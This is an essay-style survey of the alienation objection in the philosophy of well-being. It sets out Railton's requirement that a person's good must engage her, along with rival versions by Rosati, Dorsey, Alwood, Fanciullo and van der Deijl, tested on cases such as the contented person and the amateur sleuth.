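# The alienation objection to imposing objective goods on people

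## What it means for a life to go well for someone

The alienation objection is an argument in the philosophy of well-being, the study of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Most people think that knowledge, achievement and friendship improve a life. Some philosophers also hold that these things improve a person's life even if that person does not care about them. The objection is to this second claim. Its best-known source is the philosopher Peter Railton, who thought that a person's good must be able to engage that person.

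Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes *for* the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood imagines a student called Korva who loves meat but has strong moral reasons to give it up. If she keeps eating it, she feels good about her life and rarely thinks about the matter. If she stops, she enjoys her meals less, sees less of her friends and family, and her health suffers. Stopping is morally better, but continuing is better for Korva. Heathwood also separates well-being from excellence, since mastering a difficult activity can considerably reduce a person's welfare. People can easily forget this distinction when they look at an unimpressive life, and conclude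 too quickly that it must be going badly for the person living it.

Something is intrinsically good for a person if it makes her life go better in itself, and instrumentally good if it does so only through its effects. Heathwood tells the two apart by imagining the thing without its usual effects and accompaniments. For example, a person might win the lottery and immediately lose all the money in a foolish investment, go to a routine dental appointment with no teeth, or have to put up with a hug when she wants only to be left alone. She seems to gain nothing in any of these cases, which suggests that the value of lottery wins, dental visits and hugs lies in what usually comes with them. Nobody in the debate over alienation denies that knowledge is useful, but they disagree about whether it would still benefit a person who had no use for it and no interest in it.

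### Four theories and one life

Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life trying to find out how and why a child disappeared. She dies believing she has solved the case, but she is wrong. Suppose the rest of her life was ordinary. How well did those five years go for her? The standard division of theories of well-being, from Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), is into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. Perfectionism needs separate treatment, for reasons given below.

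Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good for a person and only pain intrinsically bad. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit you if you got no enjoyment from it. Hedonists hold that the sleuth's failure did not reduce her welfare, because only how her life felt to her matters, and her satisfaction felt exactly as it would have if she had been right.

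Subjectivism is the view that things are good for a person because of that person's own favouring attitudes. A favouring attitude is any positive stance, such as desiring, liking, enjoying or valuing something (philosophers usually write "pro-attitude"). The most familiar version is the desire theory, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The sleuth wanted to solve the case, not just to believe she had solved it, so on this theory she was worse off for failing, even though she never knew. But she was worse off only because she wanted to solve it. If she had cared only about having a puzzle to fill her evenings, the failure would not have been bad for her.

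Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, more exactly defines a subjective theory as one which implies that something is intrinsically good for a person if and only if either she has a certain favouring attitude towards it, or it involves such an attitude of hers towards something. The second condition covers cases like being happy about one's job. A woman may be happy about many things without ever considering her own happiness, so she has no attitude towards it, but her happiness itself consists of positive attitudes. Objectivism is the view that at least one basic human good involves no favouring attitude on the person's part.

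Because desires can rest on ignorance, many subjectivists judge a person's good by the attitudes she would have if she were fully informed and rational, an approach called idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with an orphan who began training as a monk at a very early age. He could leave the monastery to become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of those other lives. It seems quite possible that he would be better off outside, which is hard to explain if his good depends only on his present preference.

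Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Hooker defends a list of five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. The sleuth had pleasure, but her supposed knowledge was a false belief and her supposed achievement was a failure. On a list like Hooker's, she therefore missed out on two goods, and we can explain why without mentioning what she wanted.

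The words "significant" and "important" restrict which achievements and knowledge count. Hooker follows Thomas Hurka in ranking extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, and explanatory knowledge above shallow knowledge, so that the basic truths of physics count for more than the batting averages of middling players in one month thirty-three years ago. He thinks knowing important facts about oneself counts for more than either. To decide whether something belongs on the list, Hooker compares two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it. If that life seems better for the person living it, he looks for the best explanation, checking whether extra pleasure or friendship is really responsible. The test depends on a judgement about which life is better, and a sceptic may not share it. This is a fair worry, but hedonists and desire theorists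 have to rely on reflective judgement too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Perfectionism is the view that a person's good lies in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities, such as reasoning. The sleuth fares better on this view than on Hooker's list, at least if her investigation was serious. Her five years of sustained reasoning count in her favour even though her answer was wrong. How much the wrong answer detracts depends on whether a perfectionist values exercising a capacity or using it successfully.

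The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) also applies the word "perfectionism" to views that name objective goods without reference to human nature, and to accounts of an excellent life, which might require someone to sacrifice her own well-being for other people. Only the narrower claim about well-being competes with the other three theories. Bradford (2016) remarks in *Problems for Perfectionism* that this claim has relatively few defenders and plenty of critics. One persistent difficulty is finding an account of human nature that picks out the right capacities and also explains why developing them should benefit anyone.

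### Listing what is good and explaining why

Subjectivists and list theorists can agree that the sleuth was worse off for failing but disagree about why. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, uses this difference to classify theories of well-being. An enumerative theory specifies which things are good for people, while an explanatory theory is an account of what makes them good. Fletcher compares the first to the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, and the second to the divine-command theory, which is an account of what makes any action wrong. Someone could accept the list and reject the explanation, or the other way round.

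If theories of well-being are sorted into explanatory and enumerative ones, the desire theory is explanatory, because it has no list of goods and to find out what is good for someone you have to find out what she desires. Objective-list theories are enumerative. More surprisingly, so is hedonism, which Fletcher treats as a list with one item. He gives the example of an ascetic who tries to avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels pleasure anyway, the hedonist has to count it as good for him, even though he actively does not want it. Heathwood's criterion can classify a theory like hedonism as subjective, if pleasure or happiness itself consists partly of favouring attitudes. The first criterion is whether the person must favour the good, whereas Heathwood's is whether the good may simply include some favouring of hers. Much of the confusion about whether hedonism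 is "subjective" seems to come from switching between the two criteria.

Perfectionism is mainly an explanation of why certain things are good for people. A perfectionist may accept much the same list of goods as Hooker, but adds that each item is on it because it develops or exercises a human capacity. Perfectionism therefore fits awkwardly into Parfit's three kinds of theory. A theory can also both list the goods and explain them. Aristotle, for example, gives an account of what human well-being contains and claims that this is closely connected to the human function. A theorist can also offer a list without explaining it. Critics often find such a list arbitrary, but Fletcher replies that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that hedonists have no obvious further account of why pleasure is good, nor desire theorists of why satisfied desires are.

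Reichlin (2025) goes further in *The Desirability of the Good*. He proposes that the goods on the list share the property of being desirable, which he spells out in five conditions: most people want the good most of the time; most who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before; the satisfaction lasts; people who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it; and people who lose it miss it badly. He treats these reactions as evidence that something is good for people, not as what makes it good.

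For most people in most circumstances, these differences in explanation matter little in practice. As Heathwood observes of a typical list, nearly everything on it is something that most people enjoy and want. A subjectivist and a list theorist will therefore both advise the ordinary person to keep her friends and gain some knowledge. Their advice differs only when someone does not want what is on the list and is not miserable without it.

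### The contented person

Imagine a woman whose happiness comes from engineered pleasure, meaning lasting pleasure or contentment produced by a deliberate intervention such as a drug, brain stimulation or a genetic change. The intervention is safe and does not wear off. She has little knowledge and few achievements, and she does not miss either. She could still learn and take on difficult projects, and nobody else suffers because she doesn't.

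Robert Nozick's experience machine would give you whatever experiences you most valued, such as writing a great novel, while hiding from you that none of it was real. His case is therefore partly about deception. The contented person differs from the machine's user because she does not believe that she has written a novel and has no wish to write one.

That description leaves open how she stands towards the things she lacks, and there are three possibilities worth keeping apart.

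A person may have no interest in achievement or knowledge, even when fully informed about what they are like. John Rawls imagined someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and later writers often describe this character as a brilliant and fully informed mathematician. Ignorance cannot explain such a person's preference. Objectivists point out that we would not want our own child to live like this, and Heathwood counts that reaction as one kind of evidence about well-being. The evidence is imperfect, because a parent may want a child's life to be admirable as well as good for the child. Rawls was willing to accept that such a life could be good for the person living it.

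Or she may be uninformed, like the orphan in the monastery. She has no interest in achievement or knowledge now, but something in her psychology would respond to them if she knew what they were like. Reichlin gives more everyday examples: shy people who did not want friendship until someone talked them into trying it, and people who put off any project out of laziness or fear of failure, but were glad of it once they had begun.

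Finally, she may be altered, meaning that she used to care about knowledge and achievement, perhaps a great deal, until the procedure that made her content removed that interest. This case is modelled on one from Thomas Nagel, quoted by Heathwood, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent person to the condition of a contented infant and a custodian satisfies the desires he has left. Nagel claims that most people would regard this as a severe misfortune for the man himself, though he does not mind it. The altered woman is a harder case, since she keeps her intelligence and has lost only the caring. Suppose that information alone would not revive her interest, since otherwise she would be uninformed as well as altered. Her earlier attitudes then conflict with her present ones, which come from the same intervention that supplies her pleasure. Waiting to see whether she misses what she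 has lost, as Reichlin's condition about loss would suggest, would not help, because the procedure has also removed whatever would have made her miss it.

In each variant, we can ask whether she lacks something that would be intrinsically good for her, and whether anyone may press it on her. Pressing could mean repeatedly urging her, withholding the drug, or reversing the procedure against her will. The last is plainly paternalism, that is, overriding her choices for her own good. People tend to confuse the two questions. They doubt that she is missing anything because they doubt that others may interfere, or they conclude that others may supply what she is missing because they are convinced she is missing it. Fletcher warns against the second inference in a footnote, saying that even if something would be good for you, it doesn't follow that others may "foist" it on you whatever your attitudes.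 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that a highly élitist theory of well-being is consistent with a strict ban on paternalistic interference. The ban would still matter if she lacked no intrinsic good, since people also press things on one another, such as medicines, purely for their effects.

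## Railton's requirement that a person's good engage them

Whether a contented person who cares about neither knowledge nor achievement is missing something depends on whether either could be good for her. The passage philosophers quote most often on this point comes from a 1986 essay by Railton, reprinted as *Facts and values* (Railton 2003). He held that nothing can be intrinsically good for a person unless it has "a connection" with something that would appeal to him, at least a little, if he were "rational and aware". He thought it would be an "intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good to suppose that it might fail to engage him even then. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, says he has found more citations of the passage than he can reasonably list.

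A person is alienated in this sense when they have no suitable connection to what a theory counts as their good. Philosophers often call the requirement of such a connection a resonance constraint, and they have proposed several ways to make Railton's wording more precise.

### What the remark commits us to

Railton's requirement concerns a person's good, not norms in general. At the start of the essay, Railton sets aside moral and aesthetic value and discusses only non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people disagree about which lives are good to lead. He did not think that moral requirements have to engage everyone they apply to. In "Moral Realism", another 1986 essay, which Railton (2003) reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats and steals whenever it suits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and then ask why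 that should matter to him. He has made no mistake about what injustice is, and his conduct is no less unjust because he doesn't care. So Railton's requirement doesn't apply when a critic tells the contented person that she has a duty to use her talents or that her life is not admirable, but it does apply if the critic adds that she would be better off.

The requirement is also quite weak. Railton asked for "a connection" without saying what kind. Fanciullo points out that this is much weaker than the principle that a person must value the very thing that is good for her. The connection might be, for example, that she enjoys something about it. And because the requirement concerns what would engage her if she were rational and aware, her present indifference does not settle whether something is good for her. She may have no interest in philosophy only because she has a false idea of it.

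Railton's requirement is only a necessary condition. If knowledge could not engage the contented person even when she was rational and aware, it is not intrinsically good for her. If it could, it may still not be good for her, since well-informed people also care about things that do not obviously benefit them, such as the survival of a species they will never see. An objective-list theorist could therefore accept the requirement and still hold that something other than her attitudes makes knowledge good for her.

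Two years earlier, Railton had used the word "alienation" for a different problem that is easily confused with this one. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he asks whether living by a moral theory estranges people from their own feelings and from each other. He is especially concerned with consequentialism, the view that the rightness of actions depends on how good their consequences are. In one example, John, a devoted husband, says he cares for his wife Anne because people should help when they are in a specially good position to, and he knows her needs better than anyone. Anne might have hoped that he did it partly for her sake. In another, Helen has supported her friend Lisa through a depression, and when Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for her. John and Helen both view their own affections from an impersonal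 moral standpoint.

John and Helen each take an interest in the person they are helping, and Railton says explicitly that their alienation is not mere lack of interest. In the 1986 remark, however, a lack of interest is what causes the difficulty, and Railton calls a conception of someone's good alienated, not a person. Even if the contented woman is entirely at one with her feelings, it could still be a mistake to say that achievement is good for her.

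One footnote in the 1984 paper bears on her case. Railton remarks there that someone can suffer a loss without noticing it and without ever having had the thing, much as we say it is a loss never to get an education or never to appreciate music. He evidently saw nothing odd in the idea that a person might be missing something and not mind, but he needed an account of when this is true.

### The informed self and the unwell traveller

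Railton starts from what a person actually wants, which he calls her subjective interests. These can't simply be her good, since they may rest on ignorance or confusion. He therefore imagines a version of the actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination. This version, A+, knows everything about A's body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, and makes no errors in choosing means to her ends.

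We then ask A+ what she would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if she were to find herself in A's actual position. Her answer can differ from what she wants for herself. A+ knows every street in the city and has no use for a map, but she would want A, who is lost, to look for one.

Something is good for A because of the facts about A and her situation that would lead A+ to want it for her, not because A+ wants it. These facts include A's existing tastes and her ability to acquire new ones, and they give A what Railton calls an objective interest. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy an objective interest of hers, and it is intrinsically good for her if that interest does not depend on any other. Railton roughly summarizes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

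Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. Lonnie craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he hopes it will settle his stomach. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, can see that he is homesick but also dehydrated, which people often cannot detect in themselves. Milk would upset his stomach further and worsen the dehydration, whereas clear fluids would soon help, and feeling better would ease the homesickness. Lonnie-Plus must also weigh how distasteful Lonnie would find the clear fluids. He might well conclude that, in Lonnie's place, he would want to want them anyway. Tad, another traveller in the same state, already wants clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. If Tad knew he was dehydrated and knew the treatment, we would say that he knew what was good for him.

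People can also discover their interests without an informed self to consult. As Railton continues the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then notices a sign for 7-Up, another familiar thing, drinks several lukewarm bottles over the day, and wakes up much better. After a few more trips, he has acquired a real desire for clear drinks when he is ill. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism, and he uses it to argue that interests are real enough to explain how people's wants change. He does not claim that the mechanism is reliable, and he thinks people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

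The mechanism depends on feedback, since wants change when acting on them leads to unsatisfactory results, whether or not the person is conscious of these. Engineered pleasure removes most such results from the contented person's life. If she were neglecting an interest in knowledge, she would be unlikely to find out the way Lonnie did. Her contentment is therefore weaker evidence than usual that she has everything she would want.

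However, Lonnie's story does not test the hardest part of the theory. Zhuang (2025) observes in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that clear fluids are good for Lonnie only as a means to health. Almost everyone agrees that information can correct our choice of means. The dispute over objective goods is about what a person would want for its own sake, and there the information may have to give her new ends.

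### Whether the informed self is a stranger

Zhuang adapts the example to test this. David is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, though there is only boring news, and he does not know there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose full information would turn him into a music lover, so that his informed self would want him to go. The actual David may still have no feeling for music. Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive that the festival would be good for this man, and doubts that his informed self's tastes give him any reason to go. If Zhuang is right, idealisation brings back the alienation that Railton wanted to avoid.

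Part of this objection seems to miss how Railton set up the question. David-Plus has to consider what the evening would be like for David, not for himself, just as Lonnie-Plus had to consider the taste of the clear fluids. If the music would bore David throughout, it is hard to see why David-Plus would send him. But if David would warm to it after the second song, calling the festival good for him no longer seems strange.

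Zhuang also argues that if the verdict rests on David's present desires, then value depends on his mind, whereas a realist like Railton needs it to be independent. But Railton says that value exists only because people do. He wants value to be independent of our opinions about what is good for us, and he openly includes facts about our tastes among the facts that determine what is good for us.

Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a more general objection, which Sobel sets out and tries to answer in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no such reason to improve the watch. Similarly, Enoch argues, correcting a person's desires makes sense if they are evidence of what is good for her. But subjectivists believe that a person's desires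 make things good for her, so it is not clear why they should want to correct those desires. Railton's thought that a person's good must engage her also seems to be about the person as she actually is, not an ideal adviser.

Sobel replies that the informed person does have facts to get right, but these are facts about what each option would be like, and they can be described without saying which option is good. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The test can be double-blind, and nobody has to decide beforehand which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream and not to something else, such as her toothpaste. On Sobel's view, a desire that someone would lose if they had an accurate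 picture of its object is in a sense not a desire for that object.

Sobel also denies that only actual desires can connect people with their good. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream on tasting it, then it suits her even if she has never wanted it. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" appeals to something about the child. Sobel thinks Railton's connection holds as long as the actual person's own motives would respond to a more accurate understanding of the options.

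I think this is a good answer to Enoch, and it deals with the festival as well.

 

But the taster in the ice-cream test stays the same throughout, while someone learning about whole lives might not. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) describes comparing a religious life with various secular ones by imagining a bird's-eye view that takes in the viewpoints a person would have in each. Rosati makes two objections to this ideal. The first, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Absorbing so much might change her character, and the actual person may not see why the preferences of that changed character should count for her. The second is that nobody could occupy the bird's-eye view, since the traits that let a person appreciate one life from the inside may prevent her from appreciating another.

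Sobel had made a similar point in 1994, arguing that someone who has sampled many possible first kisses can no longer experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone. He lists Velleman and Loeb among those who raised related doubts about whether a perfect forecast is possible. Loeb (1995) nevertheless remarks that full-information theories have survived criticism well, which he attributes partly to their strong intuitive appeal. He also discusses a relative of Railton's theory, Richard Brandt's, on which rational desires are those that would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", roughly the fullest possible correction by facts and logic. The worry is that such therapy can change the person who undergoes it.

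A defender might let the informed self live each life with no memory of the others, then recover all the memories at the end. But she would still have to judge the remembered lives as a particular person with particular tastes. It may be better to require less information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only freedom from false belief, and David Lewis only accurate powers of imagination. To assess the contented person, we only need her to compare her present life with a similar one that has more knowledge or achievement, and she could do that without changing very much. However, this modest amount of information might leave out whatever would have moved her.

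Railton could also point out that A+ has no authority of her own, because facts about A are what make something good for A. This helps less than it seems to, because which facts count still depends on how A+ would react to them. It therefore still matters whether A has reason to care about those reactions.

### Rosati's second condition

Rosati made this a requirement in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins 2019) defines internalism as the view that there is a necessary connection between a thing's being good for someone and its ability to draw a positive psychological response. Rosati begins from the idea that a person's good must suit her, and takes this to mean that she must be able to care about it. But a person can be brought to care about almost anything under some conditions. If hypnosis would make someone care about stamps, that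 does not show that stamps suit her. We need to know which conditions are relevant, and Rosati gives the person herself a part in deciding.

On her view, which she calls two-tier internalism, something can be good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

- There are conditions under which the person, considering her actual situation as someone about to enter it, would care about the thing for her actual self.
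- Those conditions are ones whose results matter to her. That is, when she reflects under ordinary good conditions, she would care about what she would want for herself under them.

Rosati takes ordinary good conditions to be those in which a person is awake and calm, thinks rationally, is not drugged or hypnotised, and does not overlook readily available information.

Lonnie's case passes easily, since nearly everyone cares what they would want if they were not mistaken about their own health. The bird's-eye view may fail, because a person thinking calmly might see no reason to care what she would want after experiencing every life open to her. In that case, those wants cannot establish that anything is good for her. Railton had noticed something similar. He thought that a person vividly convinced that her informed self would not want her to want something would ordinarily count this against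 acting on the desire, though he allowed that the adjustment might be "merely psychological". Rosati turns this common reaction into a condition.

A drawback of Railton's requirement is that a person's lack of curiosity can limit her good. Suppose a woman has thought calmly about it and does not care what she would want if she were better educated. Then the fact that education would have delighted her may not count toward her good. The requirement of calm, rational reflection would exclude her indifference if it were hasty, but she has thought it through.

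### Knowledge and achievement for the contented person

The first case is the woman who has no interest in knowledge or achievement even when fully informed about them. On Railton's theory neither is intrinsically good for her, because her informed self would not want her to seek either for its own sake. They also fail Rosati's first condition, unless we resort to something like hypnosis. Some knowledge may still be useful to her, such as how to keep up her supply of the drug. An objectivist who says she is still missing something can't point to a fact she has overlooked, and so has to reject the requirement itself. In practice we should be slow to conclude that anyone is like this, because a real person who says that knowledge doesn't interest her has usually tried only a little of it.

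Railton's theory gives the opposite result for the uninformed woman. Suppose she finds study tedious, but would come to love geometry for its own sake if she understood some. Her informed self knows this and, other things being equal, would want her to want it. Geometry is then a good for her now, even though she has no desire for it and is perfectly happy. So the requirement that a person's good engage her does not protect contentment as such. It can count in favour of knowledge and achievement, provided that she would find them engaging if she understood them.

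How strongly it counts in their favour depends on what she would have to give up. Railton distinguishes *a* good for someone from *the* good for her, meaning what is best for her on balance. If learning geometry would take years of frustration and interrupt a great deal of pleasure, her informed self might advise against it. She would then lack something good for her, even though pursuing it would not be in her overall interest. Hawkins also distinguishes goods that already add value to a life from merely possible goods, and geometry is only a possible good for this woman until she takes it up.

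Rosati's second condition may change the verdict, because it requires the uninformed woman to care, when she thinks about it calmly, that she would love geometry if she understood it. Many people do care about such facts, which is why "try it, you might like it" often works on them. If she does not, geometry may be good for her on Railton's theory but fail Rosati's test.

The altered woman's informed self knows her whole history and can vividly imagine how absorbed she was in her work before the procedure. But Railton gives the informed self only knowledge, imagination and skill in choosing means, and we have stipulated that these are not enough to restore her old concern. So on his theory knowledge is no longer intrinsically good for her. The day before the procedure, her informed self might well have wanted her to keep her interests. In that case the theory provides a reason not to carry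 out the procedure, but no comparable reason to reverse it afterwards. Anyone who shares Nagel's reaction to the man reduced to a contented infant will find this hard to accept, because the loss seems to stop counting as a loss once the procedure is thorough enough.

Rosati's conditions might give a different answer if the altered woman is indifferent only while she takes a drug. A drugged person is not reflecting under ordinary good conditions, so we could ask what she would care about without the drug, and that might be her old work. But it is not obvious that a drug should disqualify her reflection if it leaves her thinking clearly, since coffee does not disqualify it either. If the change is surgical or genetic, there is no undrugged state to appeal to, and Rosati's test seems to give the same result as Railton's. It would be odd if what is good for her depended on whether she takes a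 daily pill or had a single operation.

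## Rival ways of stating the requirement

Much of this trouble comes from asking what a person would care about in other circumstances. An apparently simpler alternative is to ask what she already values. Dale Dorsey has proposed a requirement along these lines, which Fanciullo quotes and criticises. On Dorsey's version, something is good for a person only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. That could include an attitude she would have if she knew more, but on the simplest reading she must already value the thing.

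Dorsey's version is stricter than Railton's requirement because it requires a person to value the good itself. Fanciullo imagines a man whose friendships have brought him much joy, camaraderie and affection, but who values neither friendship nor any of these features of it. The connection Railton asked for seems to exist here, but on Dorsey's version friendship cannot be good for this man.

Fanciullo compares him with Ann, whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only shames and demeans her. It would be intolerable to insist that these things are good for Ann in themselves. But it does not seem intolerable to tell the first man that his friendships are good for him, even if he disagrees, since his values may conflict with his good.

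Another difficulty is that infants, cats and dogs do not seem able to value anything, so on Dorsey's version nothing would be good for them. Some philosophers accept that adults and infants need different theories of well-being. Fanciullo replies that we seem to mean the same thing by "good for" when we say that health is good for a baby as when we say it is good for an adult.

Dorsey's requirement also depends on what valuing is. According to Alwood, Dorsey means endorsing something as good, which is closer to a belief than to a desire or a feeling. If a belief is enough, a person could meet the requirement without finding the thing attractive at all. *The Power of Belief* (2023) is also about this cognitive kind of resonance.

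### Four ideas under one name

Dorsey also writes that a person's good must fit her, resonate with her and not alienate her, and he groups these ideas together. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, thinks that they are separate claims. He finds four conditions in the literature, each of which some philosophers have treated as the resonance constraint. Something is intrinsically good for a person only if:

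- it fits her (fit);
- she is not alienated from it (non-alienation);
- it does not leave her affectively cold, that is, cold in her feelings (affect);
- she deems it good by her own authority (authority).

Fit is the vaguest of these formulations. Rosati wrote that a person's good must be "made for" or "suited to" her, but this is a metaphor, and objectivists can use it too. A perfectionist might say that reasoning suits every human being, including those who find it boring.

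Authority gives people more control over their good than Railton did, because it requires their say-so. A man may crave an afternoon in his garden and enjoy it without ever having deemed gardening good for him. Alwood sets this version aside because it assumes that nothing is good for a person without her say-so, which objectivists deny. He also distinguishes deeming something good from judging that it is. A judgement about one's own welfare can be wrong. Even someone with the authority to make gardening good for himself could exercise it, forget that he had, and later mistakenly deny that gardening was good for him.

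Alwood tests non-alienation with the case of a religious man who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. Some of his ordinary desires are satisfied, but he insists that this does not benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that he is wrong. If he makes the same mistake every time his life improves, he is alienated from his own good, yet he still benefits. Alwood thinks that every theory of well-being must allow for such cases, since people can be mistaken about their welfare whichever theory is true.

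One might reply that the man is not *completely* alienated, because he at least gets things he wants. Alwood therefore distinguishes a weak version of the requirement, on which a person must not be substantially alienated from her good, from a strong version, on which she must not be completely alienated from it. The names are confusing because the weak version is harder to satisfy. Alwood rejects the weak version and finds the strong one plausible.

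This seems right, but the religious man is alienated mainly in the sense that he does not recognise what benefits him. Railton never required people to recognise their good. The man is connected, in Railton's sense, to the things he desires, so the case does little to undermine Railton's requirement.

### Affect and the experience requirement

Alwood thinks the condition about affect is the one most worth keeping, although "cold" is ambiguous. It could mean that the person has no good feeling about the thing, or that she has a bad feeling about it. Alwood prefers the first reading. On the second, something could benefit a person without making any difference to her experience, which would leave her alienated from her own good.

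His reading leads to the experience requirement. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, states it as the claim that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects in some way what her experiences are like. Alwood thinks this is too weak because it doesn't specify how the experience has to change. On his version, something is intrinsically good for a person only if she experiences positive affect regarding it, which he takes to be equivalent to its not leaving her cold.

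Philosophers have given several arguments for some form of the requirement. Bramble argues that it best explains why nothing can benefit or harm people after they die. Others have used it to explain why only sentient beings have well-being. Another argument starts from Shelly Kagan's observation that a person's well-being is a state of that person. If so, a change in her well-being must involve a change in her. Alwood suggests that this must be a change she can be aware of. Since becoming aware of something feels like something, her experience would change as well.

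Eden Lin has argued that none of these arguments gives enough reason to accept the requirement, while Alwood still finds them plausible. The argument from Kagan's observation seems to need another step, because a person may never notice a change that she is capable of noticing, such as a slight improvement in her memory.

The amateur sleuth who died believing she had solved her case would have felt exactly the same if her solution had been correct, so on Bramble's version being right could not have made her life better. It is less clear what follows from Alwood's formula. A sleuth who did solve the case has positive feelings about having solved it, so she seems to satisfy the formula. But Alwood also writes that well-being improves only if the quality of experience improves, and the sleuth's experience is no better than if she had been wrong. An objectivist who thinks achievement requires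 real success can accept the formula but not this further claim.

Affect and valuing can each occur without the other. The man who does not value his friendships still enjoys them. Hannah is the opposite case. She has wanted a house with a white picket fence for years and thinks that a good life for her includes one. When she gets the house, she still values it but feels empty, so it satisfies Dorsey's requirement but not Alwood's.

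Hannah's case could also support a much milder condition: a person's life as a whole can go well only if she sometimes feels good. The house might then benefit her even though she feels nothing about it. The natural law theorist John Finnis went further, holding that taking part in a basic good such as knowledge is worthwhile even when it is emotionally dry and unsatisfying.

### When the attraction has to occur

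None of these conditions specifies a time. Alwood notes that Willem van der Deijl has concentrated on timing, comparing when a benefit occurs with when the person responds to it. On a narrow version of the requirement, a good must attract her at the time it benefits her. On a broad version, it must also attract her earlier, when she is deliberating about what to do.

His Homework case concerns Ben, a schoolboy who loves computer games. Ben is good at school but does not enjoy it, and he has no desire to go to college, have a career or live an adult life. His parents correctly predict that this will change. If he plays games now, he gets what he wants for a few years and then has an adult life without a degree or a job that requires one. If he studies, he gives up something he wants now but satisfies more of his desires over his whole life. On a simple desire theory, studying is therefore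 better for him.

Ben isn't attracted to studying or to what it will bring. At most, he accepts that he will probably want those things one day. The job meets the narrow version of the requirement because he will want it by the time he has it, but it fails the broad version because it doesn't attract him when he has to choose.

It may seem implausible that nothing about adult life appeals to Ben, since even a teenager presumably likes the idea of good food and a nice place to live. Van der Deijl replies that this changes very little. If only the features that attract Ben now could count towards his good, they would be unlikely to outweigh his computer games, yet the desire theory still implies that studying is better for him. Dorsey holds that a person's connection to a thing is stronger the more she values it, which makes the problem harder because the option that is better for Ben is the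 one he likes less.

In the other case, Fortuneteller, Sophie has a new relationship that is going very well. An extremely reliable fortune-teller tells her that it will end in a miserable marriage, which she and her boyfriend will both regret, and that everyone would be happier if she returned to her former boyfriend. The former boyfriend wants her back, and one of her best friends thinks he suits her better. Sophie doesn't see how he does, and finds the idea of returning to him very unattractive. But if she did return, she would come to be attracted to their life together, so returning would satisfy the narrow version of the requirement.

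Van der Deijl thinks that Sophie would still be seriously alienated, just when she has to act. The narrow version therefore doesn't prevent alienation in general. But the broad version is too demanding, since it seems possible that a change she cannot yet find attractive would be good for her. Part of our discomfort about Sophie may also come from the fact that she would be leaving someone she loves because of a prediction. We might think this a bad way to treat him, or to run a life, even if it made her happier.

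The narrow version excludes some things. If someone looks forward to her first piano lesson and then finds that playing bores her, her earlier enthusiasm doesn't make the playing good for her. However, the narrow version places no limit on how the attraction comes about. It would allow a hypnotically induced passion for stamps, so its supporters would probably need something like Rosati's second condition.

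### Positive feeling without valuing

Fanciullo wants a requirement that excludes Ann's job, family and religion without excluding the friendships of a man who doesn't value them. Replacing valuing with motivation would accommodate infants and dogs, since they also want things, but it wouldn't exclude Ann's meetings. Something must motivate her to go to them, even though she finds nothing in them interesting or appealing.

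Warren Quinn's well-known example supports the same point. A man has a strange disposition to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, doesn't enjoy flipping switches, and sees nothing good in what he is doing. If this disposition is a desire, he satisfies it whenever he turns on a radio, but it is hard to believe that this makes him better off.

Fanciullo argues that Ann and the radio man lack any positive feeling. If the radio man yearned to turn radios on, or felt thrilled at the prospect, it would be much more plausible that success benefited him. Fanciullo calls such responses affective engagement. They include enjoying and liking something, some emotions and moods, and desires that represent their object as appealing. They can be slight, and many animals have them. He notes that Railton himself later described desire as a combination of positive attraction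 and striving, rather than as motivation alone.

According to Fanciullo's "engagement constraint", something is intrinsically good for a person only if her having it involves positive affective stances in connection with it. She need not have any feeling about the good as such. The man's friendships meet the constraint because being friends with people involves joy and affection, whatever he thinks of friendship. Ann's religion does not meet it because nothing connected with the religion appeals to her.

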